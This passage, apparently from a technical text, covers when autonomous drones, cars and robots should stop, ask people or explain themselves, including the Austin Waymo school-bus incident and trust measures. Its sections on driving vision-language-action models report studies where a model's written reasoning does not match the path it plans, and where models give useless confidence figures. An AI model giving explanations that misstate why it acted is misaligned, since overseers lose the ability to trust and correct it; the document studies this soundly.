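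Holding the last command can also be unsafe. In the experiment by Ahmari and colleagues, a drone's software kept to the last heading it had accepted whenever its confidence signals were poor. Under heavy artificial noise, it accepted fewer than 2 percent of new headings. Its commands were smooth but out of date, with an average error of 3.2 degrees, compared with 0.75 degrees when the software followed every noisy heading. The errors were much smaller when the software moved cautiously towards each new heading instead of holding the old one.

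A driverless car can stop, but it may block a road that other people need. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of cars that caused problems this way. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over, but some partly blocked the road, including a ramp. In 2026, a car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the scene.

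The paper collects cases in which stopping went badly, so it cannot show how often stopping is the wrong choice. It does show that engineers need to consider where a vehicle stops and who needs to get past. They also need to consider how the whole fleet will respond, because if the drone company's data link fails, every drone in the air may head for the same surveyed field.

### How long people need to take control

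Delays matter much more in remote control, where a distant person steers and brakes, than in remote assistance, where the person only advises the vehicle. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which a driver controlled a car in another Hungarian city over a 5G network. The signal's round trip took about 30 milliseconds, and the total delay was about 120 milliseconds including the software and the car's actuators. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.7 metres in 120 milliseconds.

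People are much slower than the network. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from an automated car. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which found an overall average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 38 metres in 2.72 seconds.

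A car should allow more time than the average driver needs to take over, because some drivers take much longer. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. One study found that older drivers were slower, but another found no significant difference. Tests on real cars also give different results from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The difference may be partly because the test drivers were already watching the road.

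Takeover time ends at the driver's first deliberate movement, which may come before the driver has understood the scene. Extra time improves the takeover up to a point, but drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer.

Taking over is even harder for a drone supervisor than for a driver, because the supervisor may have just been watching a different drone over another garden. A drone descending at 2 metres per second from a height of 6 metres reaches the ground in three seconds. It should therefore be hovering before it offers the supervisor control, and it needs a plan in case nobody accepts.

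### KnowNo: asking when more than one action is plausible

A robot that asks for help too often is little better than a remote-controlled one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot whose plans come from a large language model needs to ask a question. For example, someone might tell such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

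The language model first writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software records the probability the model gives each letter. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, the robot shows them to a person, who chooses.

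With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the robot would ask if the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, but would act if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.04. The threshold comes from labelled examples (400 in the experiments), using the same ranking method that the drone company used for its unsafe sites. For tasks with several steps, each example's score depends on the step where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

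In a test on a real robot arm that sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75 percent. The robot completed 74 percent of the tasks when it could ask for help, and 38 percent when it could not. It asked for help at 58 percent of the steps, and at least once in 92 percent of the runs. A simpler method with a similar success rate asked at 72 percent of the steps.

The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the examples, that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses, and that the person always answers correctly. The second assumption failed in tests in an office kitchen, where the target success rate was 85 percent. The robot had a correct plan in 87 percent of the tests but completed the task in only 76 percent. Ren and colleagues leave human error for future work.

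### What later research has added

KnowNo can ask which bowl a person means, but it does not check whether the robot can pick it up. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that deals with both problems. The system samples ten possible movement sequences, predicts the outcome of each and has a vision-language model compare the outcomes with the instruction. If several different outcomes are plausible, the robot asks a clarifying question. If the conformal set contains only "none of the above", it asks a person to guide the arm.

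In a task of putting a cup in a bin, people intervened in 6 percent of steps. The rate was 10 percent when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16 percent when disagreement among several networks triggered the request. The measure favours a system that asks questions, because each clarification counts as one step however long the person takes to answer.

Vision-language-action models raise another difficulty, because they do not choose from a short list of plans and their errors often build up gradually. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to track how a model's uncertainty changes within each step. When trained on human labels for each step, the network triggered help requests at 47 percent of the steps in failed runs and 5 percent of those in successful runs. A conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score triggered them at 12 and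 3 percent, respectively. Labels that recorded only whether each run succeeded took much less work to collect, but a network trained on them triggered requests at only about 11 percent of the steps in failed runs.

An operator usually cares about the success of the whole task, which a threshold on one movement does not guarantee. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, test a range of thresholds on complete tasks and count the failures. They keep a threshold only if so few failures would be unlikely were its true failure rate the maximum the operator allows. From those, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help. If the operator allows 20 percent failures and wants 95 percent confidence, a single threshold tested on 100 tasks may fail no more than 13. With ten thresholds, the limit for each is 9, because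 testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck.

In simulation, the robots reached the target success rate in 11 of 12 settings, requesting help at between 14 and 66 percent of decision points. Where they asked most often, on long tasks, they succeeded only 43 percent of the time, against a target of 40 percent. Another trained network acted as the expert, so the tests do not show how people would cope with so many requests. With one robot model, the average success rate was 72 percent when the method chose when to ask, compared with 65.5 percent when the same number of requests came at random moments.

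People vary in how much they help, and sometimes they don't help at all. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an exploring robot that learns when to alert an operator, based on its surroundings, its own abilities and how useful earlier interventions were. In simulated and physical user studies, it made more progress per alert and gave operators less work than a robot with a fixed alert threshold.

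### Working out when to ask

The drone company can compare responses by their expected cost. Suppose an unsafe landing costs 500, an aborted delivery 20 and a question 2, which covers the supervisor's time and the battery used while the drone waits. The supervisor misses 10 percent of unsafe sites and wrongly rejects 5 percent of safe ones. If *p* is the probability that a site is unsafe, the costs are:

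- Continue: 500*p*
- Abort: 20
- Ask: 2 + *p*(0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 20) + (1 − *p*)(0.05 × 20) = 3 + 67*p*

Asking costs less than continuing when *p* is above 3/433, or about 0.7 percent, and less than aborting when *p* is below 17/67, or about 25 percent. The drone should therefore land without asking when *p* is below 0.7 percent, ask when it is between the two limits, and abort when it is above 25 percent.

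The classifier's confidence and the monitor's alarms together give the risk at each site. This table is based on the earlier monthly figures and the assumption that the monitor performs equally well in every confidence group.

| Confidence group | Monitor | Approaches a month | Unsafe sites (%) | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No alarm | 7,566 | 0.05 | Continue |
| A | Alarm | 434 | 8 | Ask |
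| B | No alarm | 1,348 | 0.67 | Continue |
| B | Alarm | 152 | 53 | Abort |
| C | No alarm | 415 | 1.7 | Ask |
| C | Alarm | 85 | 75 | Abort |

After an alarm, the drone should therefore ask the supervisor in group A but abort in groups B and C. Following the table costs the company about 16,650 a month, with about 850 questions and 17 unsafe landings. Asking about every site would cost 43,400 and require 10,000 questions, and landing everywhere would cost 100,000. These figures hold only if the supervisor is as good at judging sites the monitor misjudged as any others. A supervisor who trusts the drone too much would also miss more than 10 percent of unsafe sites, which would make asking less worthwhile.

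Poor confidence calibration can change the response. With the classifier's uncorrected confidence figures, the estimated risk at a group C site without an alarm would be 0.67 percent instead of 1.7 percent, and the drone would land without asking a person.

The limits also depend on the costs. If a question cost 10 because the supervisor was busy and the drone had to wait, asking would be best only when the risk was between about 2.5 and 13 percent. If a question cost more than about 16, asking would never be best. If the danger is a washing line and an accident would cost 20,000, the drone should ask when the risk is between about 0.02 and 0.8 percent and abort above that, because a supervisor who misses one line in ten is too unreliable for larger risks.

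*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested whether vision-language models follow such a rule by themselves. A simulated robot had failed at a task and could either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1, a wrong one added 10 and a question carried a penalty of 3. The simulated person gave the right cause 80 percent of the time, an unhelpful answer 15 percent and a wrong one 5 percent. Under these conditions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than about 59 percent likely to be right.

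None of the six models adjusted sensibly when the penalty for a question rose from 1 to 10. Some produced a question every time, while one did so in only 19 to 29 percent of cases. Their stated confidence was not useful either. One model gave 50 for every failed grasp, and another gave 100 even when its answer was that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that engineers should base the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties instead of the model's confidence.

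A robot may already have the data it needs to identify the cause of a failure. In the same study, a simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99 percent of the time from the robot's force sensors, while the best classifier that used camera images reached only 55 percent. Checking another sensor can be less disruptive than asking a person, which is why the drone takes a closer picture before it contacts the supervisor.

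### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and one more vehicle followed, but there was no crash.

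The car stopped and asked a person, as designers usually want a machine in doubt to do, but the person's answer was wrong. KnowNo's guarantee would not have covered this case, because it holds only if the person answers correctly. Ordinary collision avoidance would not have caught the error either, unless a child had stepped into the road.

The NTSB's preliminary account, released on March 3, gives the question, the answer and the order of events, but not why the agent said "No". It does not describe what the agent could see, how long they had to decide, or how the car's software had classified the signals. The question combined two things, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the findings in its headline, since the investigators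 have not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo had recalled the cars' software a month before the incident, and in November the regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix was adequate, as Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports.

The two possible mistakes had very different consequences. A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" sent it past children who were boarding a bus. A car can take this into account by combining the answer with its own evidence. Suppose its cameras had indicated a 90 percent chance that the signals were active, and that agents make mistakes as often as the drone supervisor, missing 10 percent of active signals and reporting 5 percent of inactive ones as active. After a "No", the chance of active signals would be

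(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 49 percent

These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were at all similar, the car should have stayed where it was and either asked a second agent or waited for the stop arms to fold in.

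## Producing explanations and testing whether they are true

The NTSB's first account of the school bus incident in Austin gives the remote agent's answer but not the reason for it. Engineers studying why a machine acted have an advantage over investigators questioning a person, because the engineers can rerun the machine's software with one thing changed. They can use this to test an explanation produced by any method.

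### Who asks what

People need different explanations depending on what they have to do next. The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Who needs the answer | Suitable form | A drone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Customers and bystanders | A short status message | "Taking a closer picture before landing" |
| Why? | The remote supervisor | The cause, taken from the component that made the decision | "The line detector reported a thin object" |
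| Why not something else? | The supervisor or the customer | A comparison with the alternative | "The driveway is a metre too narrow" |
| What can it not do? | Supervisors in training, safety certifiers | Known limits, with test results | "It misses about 5 percent of washing lines" |
| What went wrong? | Technicians and investigators | A time-stamped log and a tested cause | "A worn motor made the drone drift" |

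Engineers can tell from test results what a system cannot do, without looking inside the model. Explaining why it made a decision is much harder when the decision came from a neural network.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the result. One version computes how much the output *y* would change if each pixel *x*(*i*) became slightly brighter:

*s*(*i*) = |∂*y*/∂*x*(*i*)|

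Some explanation methods alter one part of a picture at a time and run the network again. In *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars*, Kim and Joe (2022) compared the values in a network's last hidden layer for an original picture and modified copies. Large differences indicate which parts of the picture the network needs to tell categories apart.

A map shows which pixels were important, but not how the network used them. If the map of a rejected garden highlights the fence, the classifier may have treated the fence as an obstacle or used it to estimate the lawn's size. Altering the picture can also mislead, because a grey square on a lawn is itself an unfamiliar object. A map can also look sensible without depending on what the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that some popular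 methods still produced much the same maps.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have led to a different decision. Software searches for an altered input *x*′ that is as close as possible to the real input *x* but produces another result:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

The search has to be limited to realistic changes, or it may find a pattern of pixels that nobody can see but that changes the classifier's output.

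Engineers can easily catch a false counterfactual by running the model on the altered input, but there are usually several true ones. For example, a drone might reject a driveway that it would have accepted if the driveway had been a metre wider, or if the bins had not been there. Both counterfactuals are true, but the customer can act only on the one about the bins.

### Rules and costs in a planner

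A conventional planner gives each option a penalty score and picks the option with the lowest score, so engineers can read the reason for a choice directly from the numbers. For example, the drone's planner might add up three penalties for each site and pick the site with the lowest total.

| Site | Obstacles nearby | Distance from the door | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
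| Driveway | 11 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The drone chose the lawn because the driveway's obstacle penalty was 9 higher, while its distance penalty was only 5 lower. The battery penalty was the same for both, so the explanation can leave it out.

This explanation is faithful to the planner, but the planner relies on the perception system's output. If the classifier misses a washing line, the line adds nothing to the lawn's obstacle cost. "The lawn had fewer obstacles nearby" would then correctly explain the planner's choice but misdescribe the garden.

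End-to-end networks have no such table of costs. In machines that combine a network with a simpler backup, either may be in control at a given moment, so the logs should record which one gave each command. A test on a robotaxi shows the need for this record.

### The MIT and Motional system

CW-Net, the Concept-Wrapper Network, explains a neural planner's decisions through named concepts such as "close to cyclist". Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published the paper on September 2, 2026.

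In the original planner, a network condenses camera and lidar data into a summary of the surroundings, and a final stage chooses the path. CW-Net goes between the two:

1. The network produces its internal summary, *h*, as before.
2. A classifier turns *h* into a set of concept scores, *c*. Each score indicates how strongly a concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" is present.
3. The final stage uses *c* to score the possible paths, and the car takes the best one.
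4. A screen displays the concept scores while the car drives.

The third step makes the explanation more than a commentary. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final stage acts only on these concepts, so he calls the explanations "causally faithful". Tomov is an engineer at Motional and one of the paper's senior authors.

The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also trained CW-Net to imitate the decisions of existing planners. Tomov says driving performance differed by less than 1 percent.

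The tests used an experimental planner with known gaps. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display had shown "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead.

In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the safety driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing unsafe paths and a backup braking system had been overriding it. MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* states more precisely that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the planner to use that information.

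The team also ran two online studies, one with 9 Motional experts and 30 other people, and another with 99 participants. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using recordings made while a person drove the car on public roads. The explanations made people better at predicting what the car would do, including in surprising situations, but neither study measured crashes.

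An explanation described as "causally faithful" can still mislead, because the concept score that drives the decision can have the wrong name. The Rundown notes that the paper's supplementary results show errors in classifying concepts, although MIT News describes the classifier as accurate. If the "stopped vehicle" score also rises for hedges, telling the passenger about a stopped vehicle would be misleading, even though that score did cause the car to stop.

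The explanations also describe the planner with CW-Net inside it. If a company kept the original planner in its cars and ran CW-Net alongside, the explanations would describe an imitation of the original, even if the two drove almost identically. The Rundown reports that the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen.

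### Rationales in plain language

Explanations in sentences are easier to read than a row of scores. In an early system, Kim (2018) trained one network to drive and another to describe the first one's actions in words. The training aligned the two so that the descriptions focused on the parts of the scene that had influenced the driving network. Kim compared these "introspective" explanations with rationalizations, which lack that alignment.

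Many vision-language-action models now write their reasoning first and then produce a path. This order suggests that the reasoning leads to the path, but the model's structure does not require it. Such a model first generates a text *c* from its inputs *x*, which include the camera pictures and the car's recent motion. It then generates an action *a* from both:

*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

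Since the input *x* is still available in the second step, the model can ignore the text *c* without losing any information. In some designs, the model produces both the text and the path from the same visual features, so the path does not depend on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that the text may then explain the action only after the fact.

The training text can encourage this. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning from a prompt that included the path the human driver went on to take, so a model trained on such examples learns to imitate explanations written with knowledge of the answer. Companies are still adding similar training material, such as nuReasoning, an open dataset that Motional (2026) released in September 2026 to teach driving models human-like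 reasoning about rare situations. Better examples may well improve the rationales, but that alone would not make the path depend on them.

Song and colleagues found that their models took a shortcut, planning mainly from a description of the car's recent motion and its route. A model with only that description scored 92.9 out of 100 on planning three seconds ahead, while one that also had cameras and written reasoning scored 92.6. When a model had the cameras and reasoning but not the description, the score fell to 54.6. The shortcut works because, in ordinary traffic, carrying on as before is a good guess for the next three seconds.

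They then replaced the decision stated in the first model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. Its score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4. Replacing the camera images with those from a contradictory scene made just as little difference, so the model was making little use of either the images or its own text.

When the researchers mirrored the car's recorded motion from left to right, the planned manoeuvre changed direction but the text did not. In every sample they inspected, the model gave correct reasons for turning one way and then planned a path the other way.

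### Changing the words

Planning scores are a crude measure here, because two different paths can get the same score. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how far the path moved when they edited the text. They tested AutoVLA, ORION, and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo.

Any edit can nudge a path a little, even one that leaves the meaning alone. They therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

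effect = *D*(path after edit, original path) − *D*(path after paraphrase, original path)

where *D* is the average distance between the two paths. To compare models, they divided this effect by how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA (%) | ORION (%) | Alpamayo-R1 (%) | Alpamayo-1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
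| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 10 | −1 | 15 | 19 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 1 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4 | 1 | 2 | 14 |

The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. AutoVLA and ORION were more sensitive to the presence of proper text than to its meaning. Telling ORION to do something different had no more effect than a paraphrase. These results would be expected if the reasoning were functional but not faithful.

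Alpamayo-1.5's path did respond to the meaning of its rationale, with all three changes of decision. The *CausalDriveBench* test in which contradictory rationales left this model's path unchanged used a single scene, and the larger experiment suggests that the rationale has some effect. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did. That could matter on a narrow street, though it is small for a change such as "stop" to "keep going". Blanking the cameras is also a demanding comparison, since few changes should affect a path as much as losing all camera input.

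A test of this kind needs to check both that the action changes when relevant text changes and that it stays stable when only irrelevant text changes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* requires this stability. If a path changes whenever a comma moves, it depends on the text, but the text does not explain it.

### Changing the scene

If a driving model's written explanation cites a pedestrian as the reason for braking, engineers can test that explanation by erasing the pedestrian from the camera images and running the model again. Manalu and colleagues did this for objects cited as reasons in the explanations of three of the models. They erased each object from every camera view, along with its shadows and reflections, because traces such as the glow of a tail light would reveal that a car had been there. The edited scenes covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for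 AutoVLA.

The text passed this test, since the models stopped citing an object once it was gone. The paths did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's new text called for a nudge to the left instead of the right, but the path stayed about the same. The paper gives examples of this disagreement but does not measure how often it occurs.

It does report a simpler measure, which is how often an unedited model's path matches the direction given in its text. Among scenes where the text gave left or right, AutoVLA's path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one set and 66 of 74 in another. Alpamayo-R1's path did so in 59 of 121 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, both no better than chance.

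The measure may be a little unfair to Alpamayo because it records only which side the path ends on, so a slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right would count as a contradiction. Even so, the typical end points for "left" and "right" were 1 centimetre apart for Alpamayo-1.5, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA. Alpamayo's text therefore gave readers almost no information about which way the car was about to move.

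The two tests also rank the models differently. AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its text but hardly changed when researchers changed the text's meaning. Its text and path probably both follow from the same inputs, such as the driving instruction, so agreement between a model's text and its path is weak evidence that the text caused the path.

### Robots whose text does steer them

The evidence from robot arms is more mixed, even for a single model. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports tests of DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning in plain text before moving. When the researchers swapped one object for another in the instruction, the model's success rate fell. They then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the model's reasoning with the text it had written for the correct one, and the success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points. Corrupting the reasoning text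 could also make the robot do the wrong thing.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a less encouraging case in which the same model, DeepThinkVLA, wrote that the arm was grasping a packet of cream cheese when it was not. Correcting this claim and the intention that followed from it hardly changed the arm's movements. On a harder set of simulated tasks, the researchers' method improved the reasoning, but task performance stayed largely the same.

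The difference may depend on what the text was about. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that corruption did most harm where language alone determined the goal. A camera cannot show whether a person wants the bowl or the plate, so the model has to learn that from words. But images do show whether the gripper is holding anything, and the model may rely on them for that, whatever the text says. If so, a paragraph that faithfully describes what the robot is trying to do could still be unreliable about why it moves its wrist.

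### Checking for consistency and for truth

Editing text or pictures takes effort, so researchers have looked for checks that need only the model's ordinary output. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, split the reasoning into a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre, and check five links:

- The description matches the camera picture.
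- The justification follows from the description.
- The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the manoeuvre.
- The path also fits the justification.

An output counts as consistent only if all five links hold. A critic called Pinocchio was trained to judge the links, and its judgements were used as a reward in training a driving model. On about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4 percent of that model's outputs were consistent, compared with 43.4 percent when the reward was path accuracy alone. The average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

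Google's Gemini labeled Pinocchio's training data and also judged the final results, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both the training and the evaluation. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the link.

They also painted hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's text and path both responded properly, and for the right reason, in 7.6 percent of these scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. That is a difference of about five scenes versus three, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement.

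Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, as Foutter and colleagues point out. A model could produce a fully consistent explanation that doesn't describe how it actually computed its path. Rewarding consistency might even make such unfaithfulness harder to detect.

Another check compares the model's statements with what is known about the scene. *CausalDriveBench* contains 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. It labels some visible objects as causes of the car's behaviour, some as potential causes and some as irrelevant. Across 13 models, the accuracy of the answers was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the paths (−0.1).

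Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37 percent of the questions about the scene correctly, below the 46 percent expected from guessing. A general-purpose model built on the same language model scored 71 percent, which suggests that training Alpamayo to drive reduced its ability to answer questions. Part of the gap may come from badly formatted answers, because the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. Even a correct answer about the scene does not show that the model used that information to choose its path.

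The easiest way to check an explanation is to compare it with a log of sensor readings, detector scores and commands recorded as the machine acts. If a car's explanation gives a pedestrian as the reason for braking, but the log shows that the backup system triggered it, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. The log of an end-to-end network contains fewer meaningful steps, so engineers have to rely more on tests with edited inputs.

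### Explaining a failure

After a failure, people want to know what went wrong and what would fix it. When a robot drops a mug, a useful explanation covers the failure (the mug fell), the error that led to it (the robot's estimate of the handle's position was 2 centimetres out) and the fault that caused the error (someone had knocked the camera). "The mug fell because I dropped it" describes only the failure, so a technician wouldn't know what to repair.

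One way to generate such explanations is to summarise the robot's records and give the summary to a language model. In 2023 Liu, Bahety and Song introduced REFLECT, which turns pictures, sounds and the robot's state into a written history of the task. A language model uses the history to explain the failure, and a planner uses the explanation to attempt a correction.

An explanation can be no better than the record it is based on. A robot cannot explain a failure that its own account leaves out, as when DeepThinkVLA wrongly reported that it was holding the cream cheese. In an experiment by Pathak and Krishna, force sensors revealed the causes of failed grasps far better than camera images did, but a language model given only the images may still state a cause confidently.

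A failure explanation that proposes a repair is easier to test than most explanations because someone can try the repair. Suppose a robot reports that it dropped a mug because its grip was too weak, and recommends a firmer one. A technician resets the scene and lets the robot try 20 times with the old grip and 20 times with the new one. If it succeeds 8 times with the old grip and 18 times with the new one, the repair works. Without the old-grip attempts for comparison, the technician could mistake a lucky success with the new grip for an effect of the repair.

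A repair can still work for the wrong reason. A firmer grip might compensate for a badly placed hand, but the robot would keep misjudging handles and could eventually break one by gripping it too firmly. To check for this, the technician should also correct the hand's position while keeping the old grip, and see whether that works as well.

### One aborted landing, three explanations

A delivery drone pauses 6 metres above a garden to take its second picture. The picture shows a washing line over the grass and a dog asleep near the edge of the lawn. The drone climbs away. The company could send the supervisor any of these messages:

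- "The line detector reported a thin object above the grass."
- "There was a dog on the lawn."
- "The site did not meet the safety requirements."

All of them fit the picture. A vision-language model that wrote the message from the picture alone might well choose the dog, because it is much easier to see than a line 4 millimetres thick.

The engineers rerun the landing software on the recorded picture and on edited copies. The software aborts if the line detector's score is above 0.8, continues if it is below 0.3, and otherwise leaves the decision to the supervisor.

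| Picture | Line detector's score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.93 | Abort |
| Dog erased | 0.92 | Abort |
| Line erased | 0.08 | Continue |
| Dog and line erased | 0.07 | Continue |
| A patch of empty grass repainted | 0.93 | Abort |

Erasing the line let the drone continue, but erasing the dog did not, which suggests that the line, rather than the dog, caused the abort. Repainting empty grass made no difference, so the editing itself was not responsible.

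The result would have been harder to interpret if the software also aborted for animals. The drone would then have aborted if either the dog or the line remained in the picture, and continued only if both were erased. Engineers who erased one object at a time could have concluded that neither mattered.

The log supports the message about the line. The detector's score appears a tenth of a second before the command to climb, and the command has the label "line check". The message reports what the detector found, so it would still be true if the thin object turned out to be a garden hose, whereas "There was a washing line" would be false.

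The message about safety requirements is useless because no edited picture could show it to be false. It fits every abort the drone will make, so the supervisor can't tell from it whether to ask the customer to take in the washing, call the dog or widen the lawn.

The false message, "There was a dog on the lawn", would have done more harm. The customer would have shut the dog indoors, and the drone would have come back and aborted again. The message would also have hidden a second error, because a supervisor who read it would have believed that the drone could recognise a dog. With the line erased, the drone continued towards a lawn with a dog asleep on it, so neither the classifier nor the check at 6 metres was protecting the dog.

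## Measuring trust and reliance

The false message about the dog could lead a supervisor to trust the drones too much, but the company can only infer that trust from what supervisors report, what they do, or how their eyes and bodies respond. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies about 30 such measures.

### Questionnaires

Researchers use the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000, more often than any other published questionnaire. People rate 12 statements, some about trust (the system is reliable) and some about distrust (the system is deceptive). Researchers can reverse the distrust ratings and combine all 12 into one score. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that the checklist is less sensitive than other scales and that its scores lean towards trust.

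Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale measures trust in robots with 40 items, or 14 in its short version. People estimate what percentage of the time the robot will behave in a given way, which is easier to compare with test results than a rating of 5 out of 7. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates trust in a machine's performance from moral trust, such as trust in its sincerity. People can skip any of its 16 questions that don't suit the machine. For example, someone supervising a drone might skip the question about sincerity.

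Many researchers write their own questions instead, often just one, such as "How much do you trust this system?" Kohn and colleagues found that these home-made scales were the most common measure, which makes studies hard to compare. Researchers can repeat a single question often, while longer questionnaires interrupt the work or come after it, when people have to rely on memory.

### Behaviour

The drone company already logs most of what its supervisors do, so their behaviour is easy to measure. It is harder to interpret because most actions have several possible causes.

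| What the supervisor does | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a site | Trust | A long queue |
| Overrides the drone | Distrust | A washing line in plain view |
| Opens the full-resolution picture first | Distrust | A quiet shift |
| Takes over the flying | Distrust | High stakes, such as a school next door |
| Responds slowly to an alarm | Trust | Another drone that needs attention |

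Kohn and colleagues cite research behind several of these alternatives. Busy people may rely on automation by default, people with too little to do may check it more, and people rely more on themselves when the risk is high. The evidence on response times is mixed.

### Gaze and bodily signals

Eye trackers record monitoring that doesn't appear in a log of button presses. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they monitored the automation. But a supervisor can look straight at a 4-millimetre line without noticing it, so gaze data alone can't show what they noticed.

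*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* notes that lower skin conductance, a sign of calm, goes with higher trust. Skin conductance also reflects how risky the situation seems, so a drone's supervisor may sweat because a child is playing next door, however much they trust the drone. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* points out that bodily measures also usually need special hardware. Researchers still use them because behaviour alone can hide differences in trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* observes that one person may rely on a system they consider trustworthy while another relies on one they do not.

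### Why answers and actions differ

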